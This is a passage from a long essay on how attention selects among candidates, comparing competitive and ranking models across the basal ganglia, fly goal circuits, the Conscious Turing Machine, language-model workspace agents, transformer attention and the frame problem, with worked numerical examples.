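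The circuit's structure explains how all three descriptions can seem right. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney review an influential computer model that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published in 2001. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and hold back every action, like a brake. Each action has its own channel, whose activity represents the action's salience, or urgency. A strong signal in a channel releases the brake on that action. The subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia that receives input from all the channels, strengthens the brake on every action.

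In a much simplified version of the model, the brake on each action equals half the total salience minus that action's own salience, and an action goes ahead when its brake falls below zero. Saliences of 7 and 5 give brakes of −1 and 1, so only the first action goes ahead. If a third action joins with a salience of 6, the brakes become 2, 4 and 3, and no action goes ahead even though the first still has the highest salience. The full model avoids this with a feedback loop that quietens the subthalamic nucleus as more actions compete. In the simplified version, using 0.38 of the total instead of half would release the first action again.

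Each channel in this circuit receives a total to which every channel has contributed, and no part of the circuit receives a list of actions and picks the best. The structure is central because all the candidates send signals to it, and competitive because the interaction of those signals determines the winner. Redgrave and colleagues even suggest that the switch uses mutual inhibition internally, where the candidates lie close together and connecting them takes little wiring. In *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, Guarino likewise looks for the competition in the inhibitory circuits of the striatum, the input region. However, the 2001 model could select actions without the striatum's internal wiring, so it is unclear whether those circuits do the selecting.

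The argument from wiring also proves less than it seems to. Suppose that all the units in a contest excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, which suppresses every unit by *w* times the total activity. If each unit also excites itself by *w* times its own activity, it cancels its own contribution, and only the inhibition from its rivals remains. If the pool reacts quickly, the equation for each unit is the same as before. A hundred candidates need 300 links in this design instead of 9,900, and the contest is still sticky and still slow on close calls. (A tree of local contests, as in the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of the workspace, also saves links.) Saving links is therefore a reason to expect a hub in a large brain, but the hub could be a pool of inhibitory cells that doesn't rank the candidates.

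### Testing for a central comparer

If an experimenter can't tell a competition from a ranking by its behaviour or the amount of wiring, they can remove parts. Suppose three candidates have inputs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and full mutual inhibition at *w* = 1.5. Cutting the links between the first two lets both become fully active together, but they still silence the third. Selection fails only between those two, whereas removing a ranking module would end selection among all three.

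A shared pool complicates this test, because removing it would disable every contest at once, just as removing a judge would. A central switch can also fail locally if it has separate channels. Redgrave and colleagues describe both patterns in the basal ganglia. When the brake stays on everywhere, animals hardly move unless a particularly strong stimulus rouses them. Partial damage causes narrower problems, such as trouble with tasks that use one part of the body. When experimenters used drugs to release the brake on a rat's orienting movements, the rat seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers, and biting it if it could. We would expect these results if the basal ganglia settle conflicts between actions, but they don't show whether the basal ganglia do so by ranking.

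Removing a part can also mislead researchers about where selection happens. After they silence a monkey's superior colliculus, the monkey's errors might arise there or in the basal ganglia, whose signals depend on the colliculus. Xia, Chen and colleagues report in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* that the colliculus and the parietal cortex have distinct causal roles when a stimulus captures attention, which suggests that damaging each would disrupt a different part of the process.

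Even complete access to a circuit may not be enough to establish which connections allow it to select. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* describes a simulation that was fitted to biological measurements, without being required to select anything, and could select actions anyway. A full analysis of which connections were responsible, even if limited to the 12 types of internal connection and one way of disrupting each, would have required testing over 479 million combinations, which was too many to compute.

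Another approach is to look for a part that receives all the scores, as a ranking module must. While a fruit fly walks, 85 neurons named FC2 hold the direction in which it is trying to go. Earlier experiments had found that activating some of these cells suppresses the others, which looks like a contest between goals. Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, traced the wiring in a map of one fly's brain. They found that four cells, named FB5A, pool the activity of the FC2 cells and send signals back to all 85. They estimate that these four cells account for about 95% of the inhibition. If anything in this circuit ranked the goals, it would presumably be these four cells.

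Yet the four cells seem to inhibit all the goals about equally, whichever is ahead. Nanni and Lee tested models of the circuit by giving them two competing goals and starting them in a state that favoured one or the other. In a winner-take-all contest, the starting state should affect where the activity settles. It made a difference of 114 degrees in a comparison network they had designed to behave this way, but at most 24 degrees in the models based on the fly's wiring at their standard settings. When one goal was stronger, it got about 60% of the activity and the weaker one got 40%. Nanni and Lee conclude that FC2 refines a goal that some other part of the brain has set.

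The two-unit example shows why. If the shared pool stays at *w* = 1.5 but the units no longer excite themselves, they settle at about 0.29 and 0.19 from any starting point, so both remain active. Nanni and Lee found that the FC2 cells lack strong excitation between neighbouring cells, which is the equivalent of this self-excitation. Inhibition that falls equally on all candidates can reduce their activity, but it can't make one candidate's lead grow.

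The fly result is provisional. Software predicted from images that the FB5A cells are inhibitory, but nobody has yet confirmed this by measurement. Opposite goals may also inhibit each other through another route, which could perhaps select between them if its connections were very strong. Nanni and Lee propose to silence the FB5A cells while a fly faces two competing cues. If the cells only control overall activity, silencing them should raise it without changing the balance between the two goals. If they help to select a goal, the balance should change.

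So a part that receives every score need not be a judge. A better test would separate the candidates from the signals that report their strength. This might be possible in the basal ganglia, because Redgrave and colleagues describe many of the incoming fibres as side branches of pathways that run directly to the motor system. An experimenter could strengthen the signal for one action in its side branch alone. If that action then won, although the command itself was no stronger, the result must have depended on the copy of the score sent to the basal ganglia, which would be good evidence for a central selector. To show that the selector works by ranking, the experimenter would also have to hold the scores fixed and vary the starting state. Even then, a ranking module that gives the current winner a bonus could be mistaken for a competition.

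### What the difference means for the objection

The first of the four questions was whether anything compares the candidates. In mutual inhibition, each unit makes a very simple comparison with its rival. It subtracts *w* times the rival's activity from its own input, and the sign of the result determines whether its activity is driven towards a positive level or towards zero. A contest among 100 candidates contains 9,900 such comparisons. Defenders of competition overstate their case if they say that nothing is compared, but they are right that nobody announces the winner, because no part has the overall result before the others do.

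The difference between a competition and a ranking matters less to the homunculus objection than either side tends to assume. A ranking module, like Selfridge's decision demon, only picks the largest number, which takes almost no intelligence. Replacing it with 9,900 subtractions therefore removes almost none, though it makes the system more robust in some ways and more resistant to change in others. Critics who object to a ranking module merely because it is central, and defenders who favor a competition merely because it isn't, are arguing about how the parts are connected rather than how much intelligence they need.

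Both designs also need signals of urgency to be put on a common scale first. Redgrave and colleagues list this common currency among the requirements for a central switch, so that the urgency of feeding can be compared with the urgency of escape. A competition needs it too, but the requirement is easier to overlook because neurons can inhibit each other whatever their firing rates represent. If the part that detects food fired twice as fast as the part that detects predators for equally urgent needs, the animal would be in danger whether its brain ranked the two rates or let them compete.

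The design does matter to the objection in one way, because it determines what information the selector gets. A part that receives only strengths can't weigh the merits of what the two people are saying, however central it is. A part that also receives the contents might be able to, and a theorist could then leave the weighing to it without noticing. Mutual inhibition makes this harder to do by accident, because the equation has no term for the contents.

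The defenders' account of goals didn't explain what decides when to give one up. Stickiness supplies a rule that needs no judge, since a goal is replaced when a rival's input exceeds *w* times its own, but one value of *w* won't suit every occasion. The walker on Baars's cliff edge needs a high value, while a parent listening for a baby needs a low one. If something in the brain adjusts *w* to suit the situation, it has to respond to what the situation requires, and the critics can ask how it does that. The problem is sharper for the inputs. The person who wrote the example chose the 1.0 and the 0.9, and no value of *w* would have corrected them if the larger number had gone to the wrong voice.

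## Where the scores come from in workspace machines

Neuroscientists can't yet say what gives the friend's voice its score of 7, but people who build artificial workspaces usually know where such a number comes from, because either somebody wrote the formula or training produced it. So for each machine we can ask which part scores the candidates, which part compares the scores, and what set the scoring rule.

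### A lottery among millions of processors

Lenore and Manuel Blum designed the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model, to have no judge. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), they start from Baars's theatre but leave out its central executive, because they think ordinary processors can supply all the directions, questions and answers it would give. The machine's stage is a memory that holds one item and computes nothing, and its audience is more than ten million specialised processors.

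At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor submits a chunk, which is a short message with a number attached. The size of the number is the importance the processor assigns to the message, and the sign marks good or bad news. In the simplest version, the size is the score. The chunks then compete in pairs in a knockout tournament. A chunk with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). The winner moves up a level and carries the sum of both scores into its next match.

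Suppose four processors submit chunks with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the first round, the 4 beats the 3 with probability 4/7, and the winner carries their combined score of 7 into the final. The winner between the 2 and the 1 carries 3. The chunk carrying 7 wins the final with probability 7/10. The 4 therefore wins overall with probability 4/7 × 7/10 = 4/10, which is its share of the ten points, although no node in the tree receives all four scores. The other three chunks win with probabilities of 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10.

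Blum and Blum prove that this holds for any number of processors, wherever each one sits in the tree. It works because the winners carry the sums. If they carried only their own scores, the 4 would win about 41% of the time when it met the 3 first, and about 49% when it met the 1 first.

The tree gives each chunk the same odds as drawing from a single hat into which every processor puts one ticket per point. Blum and Blum say they don't compute each chunk's share directly because adding up so many scores takes as many steps as the tree has levels, and because the processors know little about one another's submissions. These are good reasons to build a tree, but they concern speed and wiring, and picking a winner takes no intelligence in either design.

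How well the machine selects therefore depends heavily on the scores, as an example from its designers shows. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) defends the lottery by imagining two chunks with scores of 1,024 and 1,025 while every other chunk scores 1. A machine that always took the maximum would ignore the chunk scoring 1,024, whereas the lottery is supposed to select each about half the time. It does if there are few other chunks, but their machine has 2²⁴ processors, so the trivial chunks' scores total almost 16.8 million and the two important chunks together would win only about one contest in 8,200. Veličković and colleagues proved that the same dilution occurs in softmax. For the stage to show anything useful, nearly all the processors must give their chunks scores of almost zero nearly all the time, so the scoring has to do most of the selecting before the first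 match.

Each processor learns to score its chunks through a Sleeping Experts algorithm. If the algorithm finds that a processor's losing chunk was more valuable than the winner, the processor gives higher scores in future. If its chunk won and a more valuable one lost, it gives lower scores. Each correction roughly doubles or halves the processor's scores. If the processor that scored 2 in the example doubled its score while the others kept theirs, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 33%.

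Blum and Blum illustrate this with someone who meets an acquaintance at a party and can't remember her name. One processor quickly gets onto the stage with the guess that the name begins with S. A slower one's guess of T leads another to produce the right answer, Tina. Afterwards the first processor lowers the importance it gives such information and the second raises it.

This explains where the scores come from, but it has two weaknesses. First, the algorithm has to compare the merits of the losing chunk and the winning one. The machine has no judge during the contest, but each processor contains a small one that reviews the result later. Second, the feedback for this review works less well for importance than for facts. Blum and Blum say that it comes from broadcasts, from direct links between processors and from the outside world, and that it shows whether earlier predictions were correct.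 This works for the name, since "it begins with S" is either true or false. But "my friend looks unhappy" and "the music is loud" may both be true, and checking them against the facts would not show which should have won.

The scoring rule also has a part that feedback never changes. In a more general version of the machine, the score is the size of the number plus *d* times the number itself, where *d* is a constant between −1 and +1 that Blum and Blum call the machine's disposition. At *d* = 0.5, good news worth +4 scores 6 and bad news worth −4 scores 2. At *d* = 1, bad news scores 0, so it cannot win while any good news is in the contest, even if every processor has rated its own message perfectly.

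### Language models as scorers

In *CTM-AI* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including both Blums, built a working version whose processors are language models and software tools. In one test, the system has to detect sarcasm. One processor receives the sound, another the pictures and a third the words. Each writes a summary and rates it for relevance, confidence and surprise. The score is relevance plus confidence plus 0.2 times surprise. Because fewer than ten processors are usually active, the team replaced the tree with a single draw, which picks the winner by softmax over all the scores.

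The designers chose a weight of 0.2 for surprise to favour reliable summaries that stick to the question. Suppose one summary has ratings of 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for confidence and 0.5 for surprise, and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Their scores are 1.8 and 1.6. If surprise counted in full, the scores would be 2.2 and 2.4, and the second summary would be more likely to win. The processors' ratings are the same in both cases, so the designers' weight determines which summary has the advantage.

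The scores carry useful information. On the sarcasm test, the system's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 72.2 out of 100. It fell to 66.8 when Yu and colleagues picked the winner at random and to 62.9 when they picked the lowest-scoring candidate. The rating method also mattered. On a test of using software tools, the system completed 62.9% of tasks with the three-part rating but 55.0% with a score based on the model's own yes-or-no answers.

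The working version does not use the Sleeping Experts algorithm. After each round, every processor adds the winning summary to its memory and rates its next summary in light of it. Average confidence on the sarcasm test rose from 0.71 in the first round to 0.73 in the second, although the system received no outside feedback on whether it was right. Performance also rose, from 65.0 with one round to 73.8 with four, so the extra rounds did more than bring the processors into agreement. They also let processors exchange information directly, which may account for part of the gain.

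In the most telling test, the team replaced the model behind the text processor with a stronger one, OpenAI's o3. Overall performance rose to 78.1, yet the text processor won only 22.5% of the contests. When it did win, the system was right 82.5% of the time. A good scorer apparently has to give itself low scores when it has little to offer, which requires some understanding of the question. The processors in this machine receive narrow inputs but can understand a broad range of things. A theorist who used them to explain attention would be assuming that something can already tell what is relevant.

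Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, rely on the same ability. They argue that if workspace theory is correct, it would be easy to make a language agent conscious. A language agent is a language model inside a program that stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences. They start from simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. When one of these characters acts, its program ranks the sentences in its memory by a weighted sum of importance, relevance and recency. The language model supplies the importance and relevance scores.

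Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose dividing that memory into separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, with a workspace in the middle. A "competition function" then picks, say, 50 items to enter the workspace. Ten places always go to the perceptions that the perception module rates most salient. The other 40 go to the beliefs, desires and plans that come highest in the weighted ranking. They count salience and importance as bottom-up attention, and relevance to the current situation as top-down attention. A second function scores the items already in the workspace and discards those below a threshold, such as the median score of the newcomers.

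Despite its name, the competition function is a ranking module. The candidates don't weaken one another, and an item loses only because others have filled the places. The quotas matter as much as the scores. The eleventh most salient perception is left out even if it is a fire alarm, while on a quiet day ten dull perceptions get in ahead of an urgent plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would not mind the objection that this is too simple to be a real contest. They deny that a workspace needs ignition because they don't see why coherent action would require it, which is reasonable for their purpose. But most of the intelligence in their selection step is in the relevance score, which comes from a language model that understands both the item and the situation.

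Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, goes further and reintroduces a judge. The design, called Global Workspace Agents, gives different instructions to several language models. A Generator writes a set of candidate thoughts. A Critic scores each one from −5 to +5 and adds a written critique. A Meta Agent then reads the thoughts and critiques, picks one thought, and decides whether the system should reply or think for longer. Shang states that the Meta Agent does not simply take the highest score, since a number may miss nuances. It could, for example, pick a thought scored +3 over one scored +4.

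The Meta Agent is fully a judge, and Shang describes it as the system's executive control hub. This design and the Conscious Turing Machine both descend from Baars's theatre, but Shang's gives the director a larger role, while the Conscious Turing Machine removes the director. A single Generator writes all the candidates in Shang's version, so they don't come from rival specialists.

One part of Shang's design does regulate thought without understanding it. To keep the system from repeating itself, a formula adds α*e*^(−β*H*) to the Generator's temperature, which sets how freely a language model departs from its most likely wording. *H* is meant to measure the variety of recent thoughts. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the temperature rises by 0.5 when the system is stuck on one theme (*H* = 0) and by 0.25 when it is spread evenly over two (*H* ≈ 0.69). Like Botvinick's conflict monitor, the formula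 needs no information about which thought would be better. As written, though, *H* measures how clearly the latest thought belongs to a single cluster, so a thought at the centre of a new cluster could raise the temperature as if the system were stuck.

Hand-written scores can work well without a component as sophisticated as a Meta Agent. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a social platform where "digital twins", language models that imitate the users, talk to each other to find out whether two people would get on. The platform includes modules based on workspace theory, but the best evidence about scoring comes from a separate funnel that picks people to meet. A formula first ranks 200 candidates, weighting similar personality at 60%, shared interests at 25%, diversity at 10% and a detailed profile at 5%. The twins of the top 20 then hold short conversations. A final score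 gives 70% of the weight to the formula and 30% to the conversation, and the user sees the top five.

A different language model, which did not know how the matches had been chosen, rated them out of 5 for 30 users. Random matches averaged 2.21, the formula alone 2.82 and the full funnel 3.08. The formula took about three thousandths of a second and the full funnel more than five minutes. Most of the improvement therefore came from the formula, which is a fixed weighted sum. But the formula also limits the more sophisticated stage, because anyone it ranks below 20th never gets a conversation. In a smaller test with five users, Ye and colleagues let 50 candidates through instead of 20, and the average rating rose from 2.80 to 3.02. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that the first ranking had excluded some good matches.

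### Scores that come from training

Designers can also have the machine learn its scoring rule. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network of specialist modules that does this. Its example is driving a car, where one specialist might track the lane, another might steer, and others might respond to loud noises. The specialists compete to write to a small shared memory, and then all of them read its contents.

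Each slot in the memory produces a query, a list of numbers computed from its current contents. Each specialist produces a key, a similar list computed from its own state. To get a score, the network multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. Suppose the query is (2, 1), the noise specialist's key is (1, 3) and the lane specialist's key is (2, 0). The noise specialist scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and the lane specialist scores 4. If only one may write, the noise specialist does. If the slot's contents then change and its query becomes (2, 0), the scores become 2 and 4, and the lane specialist wins although neither specialist has changed.

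This puts Baars's reply about goals into a formula, since the content that won earlier helps determine what wins next. It also suggests how a goal could be translated into the right settings. Learned weights turn the memory's contents into a query, and training adjusts those weights until the whole network performs its task well, so no designer has to specify that loud noises matter when driving. However, a query computed from contents unlike those in its training might favour the wrong specialist.

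In one version, softmax blends the specialists' contributions according to their scores. In another, top-*k*, only the *k* highest scorers may write to the shared memory. Top-*k* is a ranking module, though Goyal and colleagues describe both versions as competition. They use a shared memory for the same practical reason that Redgrave and colleagues proposed a central switch, which is to avoid connecting every unit to every other. If 100 specialists all attend to one another, the network computes 10,000 scores at each stage. With a memory of eight slots, it computes 800 for writing and 800 for reading.

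Many large language models make a similar selection within a single layer. A "mixture of experts" layer contains many small networks, and a router picks a few of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. The router scores every expert and passes the token to those with the highest scores. It learns, along with the rest of the model, to predict which experts will be useful before any of them has run. Autonomy-of-Experts, a design from 2025, has no router to score the experts. Each expert begins its own computation, the strength of its internal activity serves as its score, and only the most active experts finish. This resembles Pandemonium. Part of the model still has to rank the experts by their scores.

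Almost all current language models are transformers, which use the same kind of query and key throughout. As Goyal and colleagues point out, each position in the text acts as a specialist. When the model processes the word "it" in a sentence about a dog and a cat, that position's query might match the key for "dog" with a score of 2 and the key for "cat" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives "dog" 73% of the weight and "cat" 27%. The position then takes in information from both in those proportions. If a third word also scores 1, the share for "dog" falls to 58%, even though its score hasn't changed.

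The positions compete in the sense that one can gain weight only if others lose it. They don't suppress one another over time, and those with low weights usually keep some influence. There is a separate competition for each position, repeated several times in each layer, so "dog" may get a high weight at one position and a low weight at the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this kind of pairwise exchange with a workspace, where the modules pool their information in one place. Softmax attention therefore gives a transformer plenty of local selection but not, by itself, a workspace.

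The machines answer the three questions as follows:

| Machine | What scores the candidates | What compares the scores | What set the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Turing Machine | Each processor scores its own chunk | Local lotteries in a tree | Built-in learning from feedback, and a fixed disposition |
| CTM-AI | Each processor rates its own summary | One softmax lottery | Designers' weights and the language models' training |
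| Language agent with a competition function | The modules and a language model | A ranking with reserved places | Designers' formula and the language model's training |
| Global Workspace Agents | The Critic | The Meta Agent, which also reads the contents | Designers' instructions and the language models' training |
| Cognibit's matching funnel | A formula, then simulated conversations | Two rankings | Designers' weights and the language models' training |
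| Shared workspace of specialist modules | The match between memory and specialist | Softmax or a top-*k* ranking | Training on the task |
| Mixture of experts with a router | The router | A ranking | Training with the rest of the model |
| Autonomy-of-Experts | The strength of each expert's own activity | A ranking | Training with the rest of the model |
| Transformer attention | The match between two positions | A softmax at each position | Training with the rest of the model |

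The Meta Agent is the only comparer in the table that needs to understand anything. The others add, divide, sort or draw lots. The critics of competition are therefore right that the interesting work happens before the comparison, but it does not follow that a judge does it. A router or a query is a set of multiplications, and it favours useful candidates because of training that ended before the contest began. But when a machine uses a language model as a scorer, the scorer can identify what is relevant, and the design of the workspace does not explain how, so an explanation would have to come from inside the language model.

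### Signs of a contest inside a language model

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), who developed the neural version of workspace theory, consider whether a transformer might acquire a workspace that nobody designed. They comment on experiments by Anthropic researchers on the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that dispose the model to say a particular word across many contexts, and they call the set of these patterns the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer, but it seems to have an outsized influence on reasoning.

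In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named the franc when asked for the currency used before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The J-space seems to be needed for explicit answers but not for routine prediction of the next word.

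What enters the J-space also depends on the task. A language model tracks how many characters it has written on a line, which helps it predict where the line will end. This count normally stays out of the J-space but appears there when a task requires the model to work with it. Like the guest listening for mentions of the mayor, the model can select a normally hidden quantity when a task calls for it. The reward-trained gates of Hazy and colleagues could not do this. Nobody wrote a formula for the importance of character counts. Dehaene and Naccache stress that the J-space emerged from training that did not explicitly aim to produce it, and they think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning.

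They are more cautious about how contents enter the workspace. Their theory requires competitive, all-or-none entry, and they found that the Anthropic researchers had shown limited capacity but not this kind of entry. The capacity seemed too large, at about 25 active concepts, when people can typically hold three or four items in working memory. The brain also sustains a winning content through loops of activity, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last.

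The Anthropic team added analyses while the commentary was being written, partly in reply to questions from Dehaene and Naccache. When the input was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one reading. The model's performance fell, though only moderately, when it had to maintain a concept while doing arithmetic. The 25 concepts were mostly facets of a few ideas, with one or two in each layer and about six overall, and the ideas changed abruptly when the topic did. Dehaene and Naccache take these results as evidence that the system has limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

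The lack of loops is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The steps in the earlier numerical example of ignition were moments in time, but they could also be layers in a network, each applying the same rule to the previous layer's output. Dehaene and Naccache make the same general point, that depth could stand in for time. They add that a model that takes its own output as input while generating text has a kind of loop.

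The result with ambiguous evidence is the best sign of all-or-none selection so far, but it does not show that the two readings competed. One might have suppressed the other, or later layers might have computed the likelier reading and passed on only that. The technique that swapped Spanish for French could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could strengthen one reading in a middle layer while keeping the evidence the same. If the other reading then weakened in later layers, that would suggest the two interact.

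Dehaene and Naccache propose three tests of entry. The first is to show the same picture at many levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. If the theory applies, activity in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the J-space should switch on suddenly. The second is to use pictures at the threshold and check whether the responses fall into two groups, as they did in people who heard faint sounds. A language model does essentially the same computation every time it gets the same input, so the experimenters would have to introduce some variation, such as a little noise in the picture. The third is to ask the model to hold two concepts at once and see whether one impedes the other. The arithmetic result is a first step towards this test, and its moderate effect suggests that any bottleneck is wider than the human one.

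They also suggested borrowing tests that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious processing in people, and the team tried versions of some of them. In one, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either that country or a different one, depending on the condition. When the researchers removed the pattern for "France" from the early layers of the J-space, the model could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when it had to name a different country. An instruction to avoid the obvious answer has to work against the strongest candidate in the competition, and here it apparently could do so only if that candidate was represented in the J-space.

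These experiments show that a task can change which contents gain influence, but they don't identify what gives the right content its advantage. In the case of the character count, some combination of learned queries and keys presumably detects that the task requires the count and strengthens it. Researchers could look for those parts of the network and switch them off one at a time. If many small parts each contributed a little, the scoring would be as distributed as the Blums hoped. If a single part responded to every kind of instruction and strengthened whatever content each one required, critics could reasonably call it the judge.

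## Whether the right content can win when no part knows what is right

A competition without a judge could still select badly. Theorists imagined a judge because attention usually selects well, so that the listener follows her friend and mostly misses things she can safely miss. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, calls explaining intelligence a fundamental task of psychology. He borrows the psychologist Clark Hull's question of why behaviour is "so generally adaptive". A judge who knew what mattered would answer that question only by assuming the knowledge that needs explaining, so a theory of competition needs another answer.

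### The robot and the bomb

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the frame problem: how can a system find what is relevant to a task without checking everything it knows? The name first referred to a narrower puzzle in logic. A program that reasons in formal logic can't infer that painting a chair leaves it in the same place unless someone writes a rule saying so. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, it could need nearly 100,000 such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the puzzle in logic, but the wider problem remains.

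Dennett illustrated the wider problem with three robots. Each has to fetch an object from a wagon that also holds a bomb about to explode. The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room and brings the bomb with it. The second tries to work out every consequence before acting, and the bomb goes off while it is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that the walls will stay the same colour. The third is designed to consider only relevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the irrelevant ones to ignore.

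The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the difficulty affects any reasoning that might draw on any belief. *The Central System as a Computational Engine* explains that he suspected a symbol-processing device would have to search virtually everything in its memory to find what was relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress much like that of the homunculus. Which features are relevant depends on the context, but a system can recognise the context only by picking out relevant features, which requires a wider context.

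Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, reply that Fodor assumes a central process that examines the candidates one at a time. A search that halves the possibilities at each step can find one item among a billion in about 30 steps, so the number of candidates alone is not a serious obstacle. In a global workspace, no central process has to search. If somebody sees an inkblot that looks like an elephant, a central process would check whether it was a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace, a specialist process that is always checking for elephant shapes responds at once, and its strong signal gets it into the workspace.

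Their best example is reasoning by analogy, where the useful memory may come from any subject. They describe a computer model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called, few are chosen". It uses crude matchers that need little computation to compare the current situation with every stored one at the same time. A selector then passes the most promising few to a more careful comparison. With enough parallel hardware, the time this takes doesn't grow with the number of memories.

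Shanahan and Baars conclude that the frame problem disappears once the specialists share the work of deciding what is relevant. In a footnote, they suggest that each process could rate its own relevance and a central winner-take-all step could pick the highest rating. The hard part would then be getting each process to rate its relevance correctly.

The post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that the specialist detecting that the bomb is coming too would have to compete with endless others reporting true but useless facts, such as how the number of wheel turns compares with the number of walls. If they all fire, the warning is lost among them, but if only the relevant ones may fire, something has to determine which ones are relevant, and that was the original problem. In a comment below the post, Lloyd Rice answers that a brain needs specialists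 only for what its owner has experienced, perhaps several thousand. That would reduce the number of competitors, but the warning would still need a higher score than thousands of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry helps to separate the problem of time from the problem of relevance. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but this doesn't explain how anything could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. Parallel competition is a good answer to the problem of time. MAC/FAC addresses relevance with matchers that give high scores to memories similar to the current situation. Similarity is often a good guide, and a matcher can measure it without an overview. But an elephant-shaped coffee stain on a contract looks as much like an elephant as the inkblot does, and somebody reading the contract should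 ignore it. Dennett's robot needed a specialist that checks what is resting on an object whenever there is a plan to move it. A robot might acquire such a specialist through repeated experience of spilling tea.

### When the less valuable content wins

Even if every specialist rated its content correctly, the best content might not win. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas, 2026) shows this with a model in which modules compete for a single place in the workspace. In its example, a student is trying to solve a mathematical problem while worrying about an emotionally charged encounter. The problem matters more to the task, but the worry may be easier to amplify.

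Each module *i* has a content with a value *v*ᵢ, which stands for its usefulness in the current context. The module can add an amplification effort *e*ᵢ, and its score is *v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ. Softmax then turns the scores into chances of winning, with a sharpness β equal to one divided by the temperature. Effort has a cost, which in the simplest case is γᵢ*e*ᵢ²/2, so a low γᵢ means that the content is cheap to amplify. If a module that wins gains a benefit equal to its value, its expected payoff is its chance of winning times *v*ᵢ, minus the cost of its effort. Drousiotis and colleagues don't suppose that modules deliberate. They use the language of game theory to describe processes that amplify signals. (They say that effort may stand for attention, among other things, but that reading would be circular in a theory of attention. Feedback that strengthens a signal is a safer one.)

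The contest is in equilibrium when neither module could improve its payoff by changing its effort alone. Suppose there are two modules and the first wins with probability *p*. A little extra effort by either module raises its own chance of winning at the rate β*p*(1 − *p*). Each module's effort therefore settles where the extra gain equals the extra cost:

β*v*ᵢ*p*(1 − *p*) = γᵢ*e*ᵢ

Let the first content be the more valuable one. The contest is even when *p* is 1/2, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) equal to 1/4. The two scores are then equal, so the second module's extra effort exactly makes up for its lower value:

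*v*₁ − *v*₂ = *e*₂ − *e*₁ = (β/4)(*v*₂/γ₂ − *v*₁/γ₁)

Solving for β gives the threshold:

β* = 4(*v*₁ − *v*₂) / (*v*₂/γ₂ − *v*₁/γ₁)

Above this threshold, the less valuable content wins more than half the time, which Drousiotis and colleagues call capture. Capture can happen in this model only if *v*₂/γ₂ is greater than *v*₁/γ₁. If both contents are equally hard to amplify, for instance, the more valuable one keeps its advantage.

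Suppose the mathematical problem has a value of 1.2 and a γ of 2, while the worry has a value of 1 and a γ of 0.5. The threshold is 4 × 0.2 / (2 − 0.6), or about 0.57. At β = 1, effort settles at about 0.15 for the problem's module and 0.50 for the worry's. Their scores are then 1.35 and 1.50, so the worry wins.

| Sharpness of the contest (β) | Worry's chance of winning without amplification | Worry's chance of winning with amplification |
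|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| 0.57 | 47.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 69.0% |

A sharper contest makes the mathematics more likely to win when there is no amplification, but with amplification it also increases the benefit of amplifying, and the worry is easy to amplify. The mathematics then has at most about a 51% chance of winning at any sharpness up to about 2.28, beyond which the assumptions behind the threshold no longer hold.

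The modules can reach such an equilibrium without a coordinator. Each one could raise its effort while the extra gain exceeded the extra cost, and lower it otherwise. Drousiotis and colleagues prove that such a procedure settles on a single equilibrium if costs rise steeply enough compared with the sharpness of the contest. Their condition holds for the student at β = 1 but not at β = 2. In this model, a competition can therefore be orderly and still serve the student badly. Defenders of competition need a separate argument that it selects well, though they sometimes treat its orderliness as evidence that it does.

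Drousiotis and colleagues also prove that no rule for awarding a single place by score can both always pick the top score and respond smoothly to small changes. Suppose one candidate scores 1 and its rival's score rises from 0.999 to 1.001. Under a rule that always picks the top score, the rival's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1, and a smaller rise past 1 would cause the same jump. A smooth rule has to give the lower-scoring candidate some chance when the scores are nearly equal.

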